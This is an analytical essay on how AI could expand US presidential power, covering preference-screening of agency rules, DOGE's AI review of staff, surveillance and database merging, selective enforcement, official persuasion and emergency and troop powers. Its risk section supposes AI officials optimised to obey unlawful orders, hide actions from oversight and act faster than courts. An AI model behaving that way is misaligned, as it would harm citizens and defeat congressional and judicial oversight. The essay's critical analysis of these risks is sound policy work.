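The power to dismiss officials is of limited use to a president who doesn't know what those officials are doing. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), a lecture at the University of Toledo's law school, argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than constitutional ones. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the bureaucracy very hard to govern when he was a junior lawyer in the Justice Department. Staff can stall, misread an instruction or simply not know what the president wants. He recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general,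 would find the presidency nothing like the Army, because he would give orders and nothing would happen.

Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could remove these limits. Four of them, which involve emergencies, law enforcement, persuasion and national security secrecy, expand what a president can do. The fifth gives the president control over how officials use the powers they already have. One of his examples is an Environmental Protection Agency rule on wetlands permits. With some invented details, the process might run like this:

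1. The White House trains a model on the president's speeches, policy statements, social media posts and executive orders, and keeps it up to date.
2. Agency staff draft a rule that would require permits to fill in small seasonal wetlands. The draft goes through the model before any senior official reads it.
3. The president has never mentioned seasonal wetlands but has often promised faster approval of pipelines. The model compares the draft with that energy policy and predicts that the president would dislike it.
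4. The staff get the draft back with narrower wording. They can accept the changes or defend the original, and their managers can see who keeps defending it.
5. Every so often, aides show the president a few of the model's verdicts and use the corrections to retrain it.

Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent presidents have had time for only twenty or thirty major issues and left the rest to middle managers. With such a model, the president could in effect have an opinion on everything. Rozenshtein thinks this needs no great advance in AI. He is probably right about the screening itself, since current models are good at comparing a document with a body of policy statements.

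The third step is the weak point, because a prediction doesn't settle what to do. If the president has also promised clean water, somebody has to decide how the model weighs the two promises, and that person gains much of the power that the system supposedly gives the president. Niu's argument about whoever filters a ruler's documents applies here. The checks in the fifth step would help only a little. If the model screened 100,000 documents a year, a president who looked at fifty would see one in 2,000.

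The finished rule would still go out for public comment, and a court could strike it down if the agency could not justify it. Individual permit decisions are far more numerous and get much less attention, so the mechanism would change routine decisions more than prominent rules, at least while courts remain willing to review rules closely.

Steering lawful wetlands policy this way would not be a seizure of power, but the same system could stop a draft audit of the president's own spending, or a memo warning that an order is illegal, from reaching anyone who might act on it.

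### What agencies have done so far

The best-known case of AI being used on federal staff involves the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the unit Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending and staff. That month federal employees received an email headed "Fork in the Road", which offered them deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to review and classify the replies. It later asked employees to describe their weekly accomplishments and used AI to assess whether their work was "mission critical". Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without its maker's permission, so Meta had no practical way to refuse DOGE.

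Rozenshtein argues that if AI can judge whether a job is critical, it can also judge tone, loyalty or dissent, and that an agency could apply it to every email, memo and chat message. Agencies run their own email systems, and employees have few privacy rights in work communications. His inference about what the technology can do is sound, but he names no agency that has scored its staff for loyalty in this way or trained a model on the president's preferences.

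In October 2026 the federal employees' union AFGE (2026) announced that it had won a ruling against the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The judge found that OPM broke the law when it gave employees' personal records to DOGE. These records would be useful for training or running a system that rates staff, but the ruling does not show that DOGE built such a system.

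The workforce has also shrunk. Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, while the number of political appointees across government grew, according to an estimate by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service cited by the American Institute of Physics. The Partnership attributes the losses to downsizing, not to AI taking over the work. Official numbers have become harder to check. Government Executive reported that OPM took workforce data off its website in December 2026 to review whether it had published too much.

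Rozenshtein said in October 2025 that federal uses of generative AI had grown ninefold in a year, but a count of uses gives equal weight to a tool that summarises meetings and one that decides whose grant to cancel. In the first half of 2026, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from the Institute for Law and AI, said that the most advanced systems had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch. The evidence so far points to a smaller, more political workforce and scattered use of AI on staff, but not to a president running the bureaucracy through an AI model.

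### Four risks of executive-branch AI

The agenda sets out four risks of having AI systems do much of the work that officials and service members do now.

Unlawful orders would meet less resistance if AI systems replaced human officials. An official who refuses to break the law has some legal protection against punishment at work, while one who complies may face prosecution under a later president. Officials also have moral and political commitments. LawAI sees no reason to expect an AI system to face any of these incentives by default, and expects agencies to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. The recent dismissals have already weakened the incentives for human officials. An official who doubts that a court will restore her job in time has less reason to refuse, even if no AI system is ready to replace her.

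Leaks would probably become rarer too. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because someone inside the government spoke up. Agencies will build AI systems to keep secrets, and officials who know this may give those systems the most controversial work. Software could partly make up for this by keeping a complete record of its instructions, which people rarely do. One question in the agenda is whether engineers could design such systems to report to Congress or answer its subpoenas automatically. But the records won't expose anything if the president's appointees decide who may read them.

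AI systems could also act faster than courts can review their actions. A judge can block a policy before it takes full effect only if someone has time to sue. If an agency's AI agents cancelled thousands of grants overnight, the people affected would have to seek compensation afterwards, which is especially hard to get from the federal government. This is the most likely of the four risks to appear in ordinary administration, because it could happen even with obedient and honest AI if an agency were willing to act before courts could intervene.

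The last risk is that it may be unclear who is behind an action. People can usually establish whether someone they meet in person is a federal officer, but an AI system acting online need not identify itself. LawAI gives the example of someone hacking a rival politician. Governments already hide behind contractors and false identities, and AI would make this easier. A milder version of the problem could arise inside the agencies. If a model rewrites the wetlands rule, the staff can blame the model and the president can truthfully claim never to have seen the new version.

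### Is friction worth keeping?

Many supporters of closer presidential control see it as a democratic reform. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that when power is used badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". They can vote out a president but not a commissioner or a department's lawyers. He also cited an article that Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent, wrote before she became a justice. It argued that shielding officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them instead of removing politics.

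Bureaucratic friction can do real harm. Suppose voters elect a president who promised to loosen the wetlands rules, and career staff who disagree take three years to produce a draft. The voters lose most of what they voted for, and they can't remove the people responsible. AI screening could prevent this. Rozenshtein himself expects AI to bring faster service and less bias, and LawAI sees significant benefits in helping presidents carry out their policies. LawAI also accepts that reasonable people may disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on a president.

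Rozenshtein replies that professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects Americans from tyranny. That argument is too broad, because the same independence lets officials obstruct lawful policies. A better reply is that voters also elect Congress, which wrote both the environmental statutes and the civil service laws, so an official who follows those laws against a president's wishes is not defying democracy. Another is that Roberts's argument assumes the president made the decision. If a model predicted what the president would want, voters know less than before about whom to blame.

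Presidents also have more control than the argument suggests. Baker and colleagues point out that a superior can overrule an inferior officer's decision, and the president can now fire the superiors at will. A president can therefore change a lawful policy even without the power to dismiss everyone who worked on it. The power to dismiss lower staff at will mostly adds a way to punish people for objecting, including those who object because an order is illegal.

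This suggests preserving a narrower kind of resistance, in which officials carry out lawful policies they dislike but can safely refuse to break the law. Existing statutes try to make this distinction for human employees, though courts enforce it slowly. No comparable law stops an agency from retraining or replacing an AI system because it refused to break the law.

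## Surveillance, enforcement and persuasion in the United States

A president who controls the bureaucracy still has to deal with more than 300 million people outside it. AI could help the government find out more about them, enforce more rules against them and send them more messages. Rozenshtein describes the technology as a pipeline that collects data, analyses it and acts on the results. Agencies usually have to combine records they gathered for different purposes before they can analyse them, and Congress has tried hardest to control this step.

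Parts of the pipeline already run at a scale that no human staff could match. Rozenshtein writes that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company whose customers include federal and state police, holds more than 60 billion images. He adds that the FBI's tip line receives thousands of calls every day, and that software rates each one's seriousness and credibility.

### Collecting the data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge. But under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people generally lose this protection for information they share with a company, such as bank records.

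The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) narrowed the gap. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google's records located each phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes. The Court ruled six to three that obtaining such records is a search, even if they cover only a short time. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. The ruling will affect Google less than it once would have. The company received more than 11,000 of these warrants in 2020, but since July 2025 it has kept location records on users' devices and says it can no longer supply them.

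Agencies can also buy location data from brokers, who get it from ordinary phone apps. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that paying for the data should make no constitutional difference, but the Court did not address the question. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the main deportation agency, has argued that the Fourth Amendment does not cover data tied to advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers. AI makes such data more useful. A phone that is at the same address every night probably belongs to someone who lives there, and software can make that inference for millions of phones at once.

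It is also unclear whether agencies need a warrant to search networks of licence-plate cameras. In *Chatrie*, the Court distinguished an older case that allowed police to track a car without a warrant, on the ground that the tracking was confined to public roads. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that the distinction will last, but for now it gives agencies an argument for searching without a warrant. A federal agency may not need its own account, because local and state police can run searches on its behalf. In 2025 the news site 404 Media examined search logs from Flock Safety, which runs a national network of these cameras. It found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration purpose.

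### Joining the databases

In the 1960s, officials and academics proposed a federal data centre to combine different agencies' records on each person. The public objected, and Congress eventually passed the Privacy Act of 1974. Its backers wanted to make it legally impossible to build "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen". Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the leading case on the recent merging of federal databases.

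The Privacy Act bars an agency from sharing a person's records without that person's consent, even with another agency, unless an exception applies. One exception covers any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Another allows sharing for law enforcement if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing. An agency that changes a system of records must publish a notice and give the public 30 days to comment. Amendments from 1988 also require a written agreement before agencies match their records by computer.

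The exceptions give agencies a lot of discretion, since each agency writes its own list of routine uses. The act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents.

The case concerned SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to help states find noncitizens on their voter rolls. Two months later, Homeland Security linked SAVE to the Social Security Administration's master files, which contain names, birth details, Social Security numbers and citizenship indicators. According to Democracy Docket's *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database*, this gave a database covering about 26.5 million people access to the personal information of most Americans. States could then check voters in bulk. The agencies launched the new system a week after signing their agreement, without first publishing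 a notice or inviting comments.

Sooknanan threw out the changes in June 2026. She found that they violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the agencies had known the citizenship data was unreliable. Some citizens had already lost their voter registrations. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026).

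The government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) argued that no law stops it from telling states whether it can verify a voter's citizenship, and that some of the alleged harms came from independent decisions by state officials. If courts accept this reasoning, people could lose their registrations because of a database without the agency that built it being held responsible.

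On 25 September the Supreme Court let the government use SAVE while its appeal continues, according to CREW's *Lawsuit challenges Trump administration’s illegal national citizenship database*. States still could not use it for mass removals of voters from the rolls until after the November election, because federal law bars these in the 90 days before a federal election.

Tax records have stronger protection. An agency that wants a taxpayer's address from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a criminal investigation must first supply the person's name and address, which shows that it already has someone specific in mind. In summer 2025 ICE requested 1.28 million records, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. A judge later found that the IRS broke the law approximately 42,695 times in responding, according to Fortune's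 *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026).

The government has won part of this dispute. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to restrict sharing under the agreement between the two agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. But in September the same court upheld a block on how the agencies had carried out the agreement. The court warned that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful violations, FedScoop reported.

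Both sets of rulings came long after the data had been shared. A court can't make an agency forget what it learned, but it can forbid the agency to use it. Fortune noted that by February, one order had blocked mass transfers of tax data and another had barred ICE from acting on any IRS data it held. The second kind of order is more useful against AI systems, which can copy a file and combine it with others within minutes of receiving it, but a judge would need to see the system's records to know whether the agency obeyed.

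### Foreign intelligence and Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect targets' messages with Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for a particular American's messages without a warrant. The FBI's count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

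Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has continued. The special court that supervises it reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, unless Congress acts, they will generally need an order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

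Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Opponents want to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Courts disagree on whether the Constitution already requires one. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in 2024 supported the argument that it does, but the surveillance court has rejected it.

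Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans here. The definition of a search may be one weakness. The FBI's statistics and the proposed warrant rule both cover searches that use terms identifying an American, such as a name or an email address. An analyst could instead ask a model to summarise everything a foreign target's contacts had discussed that month. The summary might describe several Americans in detail even though nobody had typed their names. If the rules don't count this as a search about those Americans, the published number of searches could keep falling while the FBI learned more about them.

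Outsiders would find this hard to detect. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls AI in national security a "double black box", because people cannot fully interpret the systems and secrecy keeps most people from examining them at all. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask for briefings, but they depend on the executive branch to provide the information.

### Perfect enforcement

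Far fewer rules apply once an agency has the data and wants to rank the people in it. The Privacy Act requires records to be accurate enough for fair decisions, and its 1988 amendments require agencies to verify a computer match before they cut off someone's federal benefits. The act also forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it exempts authorised law enforcement activity. None of these rules stops an agency from scoring people to decide whom to investigate first. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help it prioritise people for arrest and track each case through to deportation.

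Rozenshtein calls it "perfect enforcement" when AI detects every violation of a rule and the government acts on all of them. He imagines a system that finds every visitor who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each one. Congress often set harsh penalties assuming that officials would ignore minor offences, so perfect enforcement could be much more severe than legislators intended. A president could still defend it as faithful execution of the laws.

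A leader who wanted more power would probably prefer to detect every violation but punish only some. Punishing everyone who broke a common rule would anger the leader's own supporters. But because nearly everyone has broken some rule, a government that can find every violation can choose whom to prosecute for political reasons.

Many families who employ a nanny or cleaner never pay the tax they owe as employers. Suppose a million households are breaking this rule and the IRS has the staff to pursue 10,000 of them. The IRS doesn't currently know who most of the million are, but an AI model that could compare payment-app records with tax returns might identify them all. Now suppose 20,000 of these households have donated to opposition candidates, which the IRS can look up because larger political donations are public. If it chose its cases at random, about 200 would involve donors. If it chose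 only donors, half of them would receive a demand for back taxes and penalties that they really owed, and no other household would be pursued.

A 1998 law makes it a crime for a president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The law might not cover an instruction to change how a model ranks a million people for audit, since the instruction names nobody. The IRS could also target donors without mentioning politics, for example by treating gifts to advocacy groups as a sign of undeclared income. A donor who objected would have to show that this was a pretext.

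Selective prosecution is very hard to prove. A defendant must show that the government spared similar people and that it acted for a forbidden reason, such as race or political speech. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles pointed out that every defendant in the 24 comparable cases their public defenders had closed the previous year was also Black. The Supreme Court denied them access to the prosecutors' files because defendants must first produce some evidence that the government spared similar people, and they had not identified anyone of another race whom it could have charged but did not.

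Defendants in political cases face an extra difficulty, because they must show that officials chose a prosecution policy at least partly for its effect on people like them. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted a few of the several hundred thousand young men who had failed to register for a possible military draft. It chose from those who had written to officials about their refusal or whom other people had reported, so most of them were open protesters. The Supreme Court upheld the policy, ruling that it was not enough for officials to have known whom it would affect.

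The law is somewhat more favorable to people who sue over an arrest. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Court gave the example of a critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at a corner where jaywalking is common. That person can sue for retaliation even if the arrest was technically justified. But the lawsuit comes after the arrest, and it helps only people with the money and patience to bring it.

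Perfect detection could make selective enforcement easier both to carry out and to prove. Today nobody knows which households got away with not paying the tax. In the example, the agency would have a list of all one million. Random selection would almost never produce more than 250 donors among 10,000 cases, so a judge who saw the list would notice even a modest bias. Under *Armstrong*, though, a defendant would need other evidence of bias before being allowed to see the list.

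The government would run less legal risk by sparing its friends than by singling out its enemies. Courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have limited resources, and people generally cannot sue over the government's failure to prosecute someone else. AI weakens the argument about limited resources, but no court has yet reached that conclusion.

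### Official persuasion

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict what other people say. Under the government speech doctrine, the amendment does not restrict the government's own messages, so officials can promote a policy without giving equal space to its critics. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to monuments in public parks and designs on licence plates. Rozenshtein argues that these cases do not limit the volume or sophistication of official speech. In the past, the cost of staff and airtime limited both, but AI largely removes that cost.

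Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a White House system sends every citizen a different defence of the president. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime gets fake local crime statistics and a warning that the investigation threatens police funding. A law student next door who cares about civil liberties reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. The system tests which messages work and adjusts them. Rozenshtein points to leaked documents describing a similar product from a Chinese company.

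He is mostly right about the First Amendment, but Congress's spending laws have long barred agencies from paying for unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule while promoting a clean water regulation. The agency had written a message for supporters to post from their own social media accounts, and readers could not tell that the agency had written it. An agency that posted large numbers of disguised AI messages would probably break the same rule. The accountability office can report a violation but cannot punish anyone for it.

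In the scenario, the White House also persuades social media companies to bury news of congressional hearings. The doctrine covers such a request but not a threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike.

Experiments suggest that AI can change people's minds, but by less than the scenario requires. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The average conversation moved opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale, and a version tuned to be as persuasive as possible moved them by about sixteen. Tailoring arguments to each person added very little, which counts against the idea that the Ohio neighbours need different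 messages. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Opinions about candidates are harder to shift. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a model that argued for one of the candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, a small shift but roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in earlier elections. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points.

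The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. A president's system would have to reach people scrolling past, many of whom distrust the government, and opponents could respond with their own AI. But newer models may be more persuasive than the ones tested. Official persuasion deserves attention because a shift of a few percentage points could decide a close election, but the evidence doesn't support Rozenshtein's stronger claim that it would make resistance to the other mechanisms impossible. Surveillance and selective enforcement look more dangerous because they work even on people who remain unconvinced.

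### The case for these tools, and proposed reforms

The government has good reasons to want better detection. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud costs federal programmes between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. The Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. In *Chatrie*, police had witness interviews and camera footage but no suspect until they obtained the phone records.

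Automated enforcement could also be fairer. Officials who choose cases by hand bring their own prejudices, and Rozenshtein accepts that software might better satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by treating identical violations the same way. This argument supports systems that apply one published rule to everyone, but not systems that find every violator and let the president's appointees choose whom to target.

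Most of the benefits do not require unlimited data sharing. An agency looking for stolen cheques does not need to know who people vote for, where they worship or who they write to. This is a reasonable argument for the Privacy Act's older approach, which ties data to the purpose an agency collected it for. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (2026), Bloch-Wehba argues that the act now needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

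The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed a version in 2024, but it did not become law. Laperruque and Ringrose think legislation would be faster than litigation, since agencies keep their purchases secret and a constitutional challenge can take years. A separate Senate bill would renew Section 702 with a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. To remain effective when agencies search with language models, the requirement would also have to cover questions that draw out information about Americans without naming them.

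These proposals mostly limit what the government can know, but an agency could still misuse data it held lawfully. Congress could address selective enforcement more directly by requiring agencies to record every violation their software finds and why they pursued or dropped it. Judges could then inspect the record without waiting for a defendant to prove anything. The nanny-tax scheme would be easy to spot in such a record, provided the agency could not delete the entries for households it chose not to pursue.

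## Emergency powers and troops inside the United States

A president can use surveillance and selective enforcement without a crisis. But a president who can point to a crisis gains further powers, including, in some circumstances, the power to send soldiers into American cities. Congress wrote most of these powers into law, often for good reasons, and has found them much harder to take back than to grant.

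### What an emergency unlocks

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for activating more than a hundred powers that Congress has granted in other laws. The president signs a declaration, names the laws he intends to use and notifies Congress. The act doesn't define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by issuing a short notice.

Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override the veto. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed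 that resolution. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 emergencies still in force, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

Presidents rely most often on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Until the emergency ends, he can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has any interest. Americans with foreign ties can also lose access to their money. In 2006 the Treasury froze the funds of KindHearts, a Muslim charity in Ohio, while it investigated suspected links to Hamas. A judge ruled in 2009 that the Treasury had needed a warrant, but by then the charity had gone more than three years without its money.

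The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, without declaring an emergency, make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, as Trump did with General Motors and ventilators in 2020. He can also allocate scarce materials and demand information from an industry. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the possibility of using the act to force an AI company to supply a model without its usual safeguards, but it is unsettled whether the act allows this. Most of the act expires every few years unless Congress votes to renew it, whereas ending emergency powers under the National Emergencies Act takes a two-thirds vote in Congress.

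### How courts sort a president's claims

In April 1952, with a steel strike looming during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills. No statute allowed this, and five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power. Eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he gave the mills back.

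Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. A president is in the strongest position when Congress has authorised his action, because he has his own powers plus all those Congress can give him. If Congress has been silent, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome tends to depend on circumstances. If he acts against Congress's will, he can rely only on powers the Constitution gives him alone, and courts examine any claim to such powers closely. Much of the argument in emergency cases is therefore about what Congress meant.

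In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not include the power to tax them. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates at will, once raising a duty on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent and, the next day, to 125 percent. The government conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so it had to rely on IEEPA.

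The justices did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were genuine emergencies, a question the government had argued no court could review. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage that only two other justices joined, that on the government's view only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. So a president can still declare an emergency over almost anything, but the declaration gives him only the powers that Congress attached to it.

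The administration imposed replacement tariffs under another trade law within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days. The ruling thus replaced an open-ended power with a limited one, but the government had already collected more than $130 billion.

### Whether AI would make emergencies permanent

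Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on emergency powers has always been that wars and other crises end. He thinks AI removes this limit because it gives foreign attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, so the threat never goes away. Each response also leaves behind monitoring systems that the government can use next time. He adds that the president's own AI systems may soon assess the threats and determine what counts as an emergency.

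An emergency declaration requires the president's signature, but an AI system's assessments could supply a reason to sign whenever the president wanted one. Suppose a system reviews 100,000 serious network intrusions a year and wrongly attributes one in every thousand to a foreign government. That makes 100 false attributions a year, or about two a week, so a president looking for a pretext would only have to wait a few days, and could sincerely believe the attribution was correct. A judge who asked for the evidence might get a classified score that nobody could explain.

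The claim about permanence is weaker, because emergencies became permanent long before AI. The emergency over Iran has outlasted seven presidencies. What a president could do with a new emergency matters more, and Rozenshtein's own scenario is a good test. In it, a foreign power uses AI to attack infrastructure such as the power grid. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his inherent constitutional authority. AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions, and the monitoring continues after the crisis passes in 48 hours.

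Existing law would support much of the immediate response. The president could freeze the attackers' assets under IEEPA and use the Defense Production Act to give damaged utilities priority for replacement transformers. A 2015 law lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders to utilities once the president declares a grid emergency in writing. The orders expire after 15 days, but the secretary can renew them.

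None of these laws allows the government to read everyone's traffic. IEEPA excludes personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and other statutes make most wiretapping without a court order a crime. A president who ordered this would, in Jackson's terms, be acting against Congress's will. The most worrying exception is an old provision of communications law that lets a president take control of or close communications facilities when he proclaims a threat of war. No court has decided how it applies to the internet.

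But a president could run the programme in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. In 2004, senior Justice Department officials refused to certify part of the programme as legal and prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. The public found out more than four years after the programme began, when the New York Times reported it. Both checks worked because enough people knew what was happening. A monitoring system that needed only a few operators and lawyers would have fewer people to object or leak.

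Courts have rejected some such claims and upheld others. Rozenshtein cites the rulings that upheld Lincoln's blockade of the South, the internment of Japanese Americans and Trump's first-term travel bans. He acknowledges exceptions, including *Youngstown* and *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), which gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention, more than six years after the first arrived. He gave his lecture in October 2025, before the tariff ruling and the courts' main decisions on troops. Those rulings make his statement that courts defer "almost automatically" look too strong. They also suggest that judges are more willing to rule that a president has misread a statute than that his emergency is not real.

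### When soldiers can act as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers may guard a base or deliver water after a hurricane, but they normally may not make arrests or search homes. The ban stays in force unless Congress changes it. It does not cover the National Guard, the states' part-time forces, while they serve under their governors. Prosecutors have hardly ever charged anyone under the act. It restrains the military mostly because military lawyers advise commanders to obey it and judges can order soldiers to stop.

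The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a set of laws that dates back to 1807. It allows a president to use the regular military or the Guard in three situations:

- A state asks for help against an insurrection.
- The president considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Violence or conspiracy in a state deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state won't protect them, or it obstructs federal law.

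The Insurrection Act is the most dangerous of these statutes in the hands of a president who wants to seize power, because there are few checks on its use. Before deploying troops, the president must order the people involved to disperse, but he needs no approval from Congress or a judge. The act sets no time limit, so the president decides when the deployment ends unless Congress passes a new law over his veto or a court intervenes. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the president's judgment that a similar emergency existed as conclusive. Later rulings left courts more room to review what troops do once they arrive.

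Federal deployment has also protected people from their own state governments. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court order. President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students in. If governors had been able to veto every federal deployment, the court order might have gone unenforced.

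A separate statute lets a president call the Guard into federal service, which takes command away from the governor. It applies when there is an invasion, a rebellion or a danger of either, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Trump relied on this statute, rather than the broader Insurrection Act, for the deployments that produced the leading court cases. Presidents have also long claimed an inherent power to use regular troops to protect federal staff and property.

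### The deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, Trump took control of about 4,000 members of the California National Guard and sent 700 Marines. No president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965, according to Fortune (2025). Troops arrived on 8 June and California sued the next day. On 12 June the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ordered the president to return control to the governor. A week later an appeals court suspended the order, and the troops stayed.

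In September the same trial judge, Charles Breyer, found that soldiers in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by doing police work such as controlling crowds and blocking traffic. The appeals court put that ruling on hold as well.

On 4 October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to deploy in Chicago, and the next day he sent Guard troops from Texas. A judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and this time the appeals court left the block in place. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to lift it, with three justices dissenting (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025).

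The majority's reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government said the term meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, but the Court concluded that it probably means the regular military. On that reading, a president can call up the Guard under this clause only if the regular military could legally enforce the law in that place but is unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act rarely allows the military to enforce the law. The ruling came at a preliminary stage, and the Court left open whether judges may review a president's factual findings.

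Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about the Court's reasoning. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and regular troops too far away. Under the Court's reading, he wrote, the president presumably could not call up the nearby Guard under this clause to save the judges. He added that the ruling did not address the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to protect federal property, and that it might lead presidents to send regular soldiers instead. According to the legal site Just Security, those two powers remain available, but the majority's reasoning creates significant new obstacles to using them.

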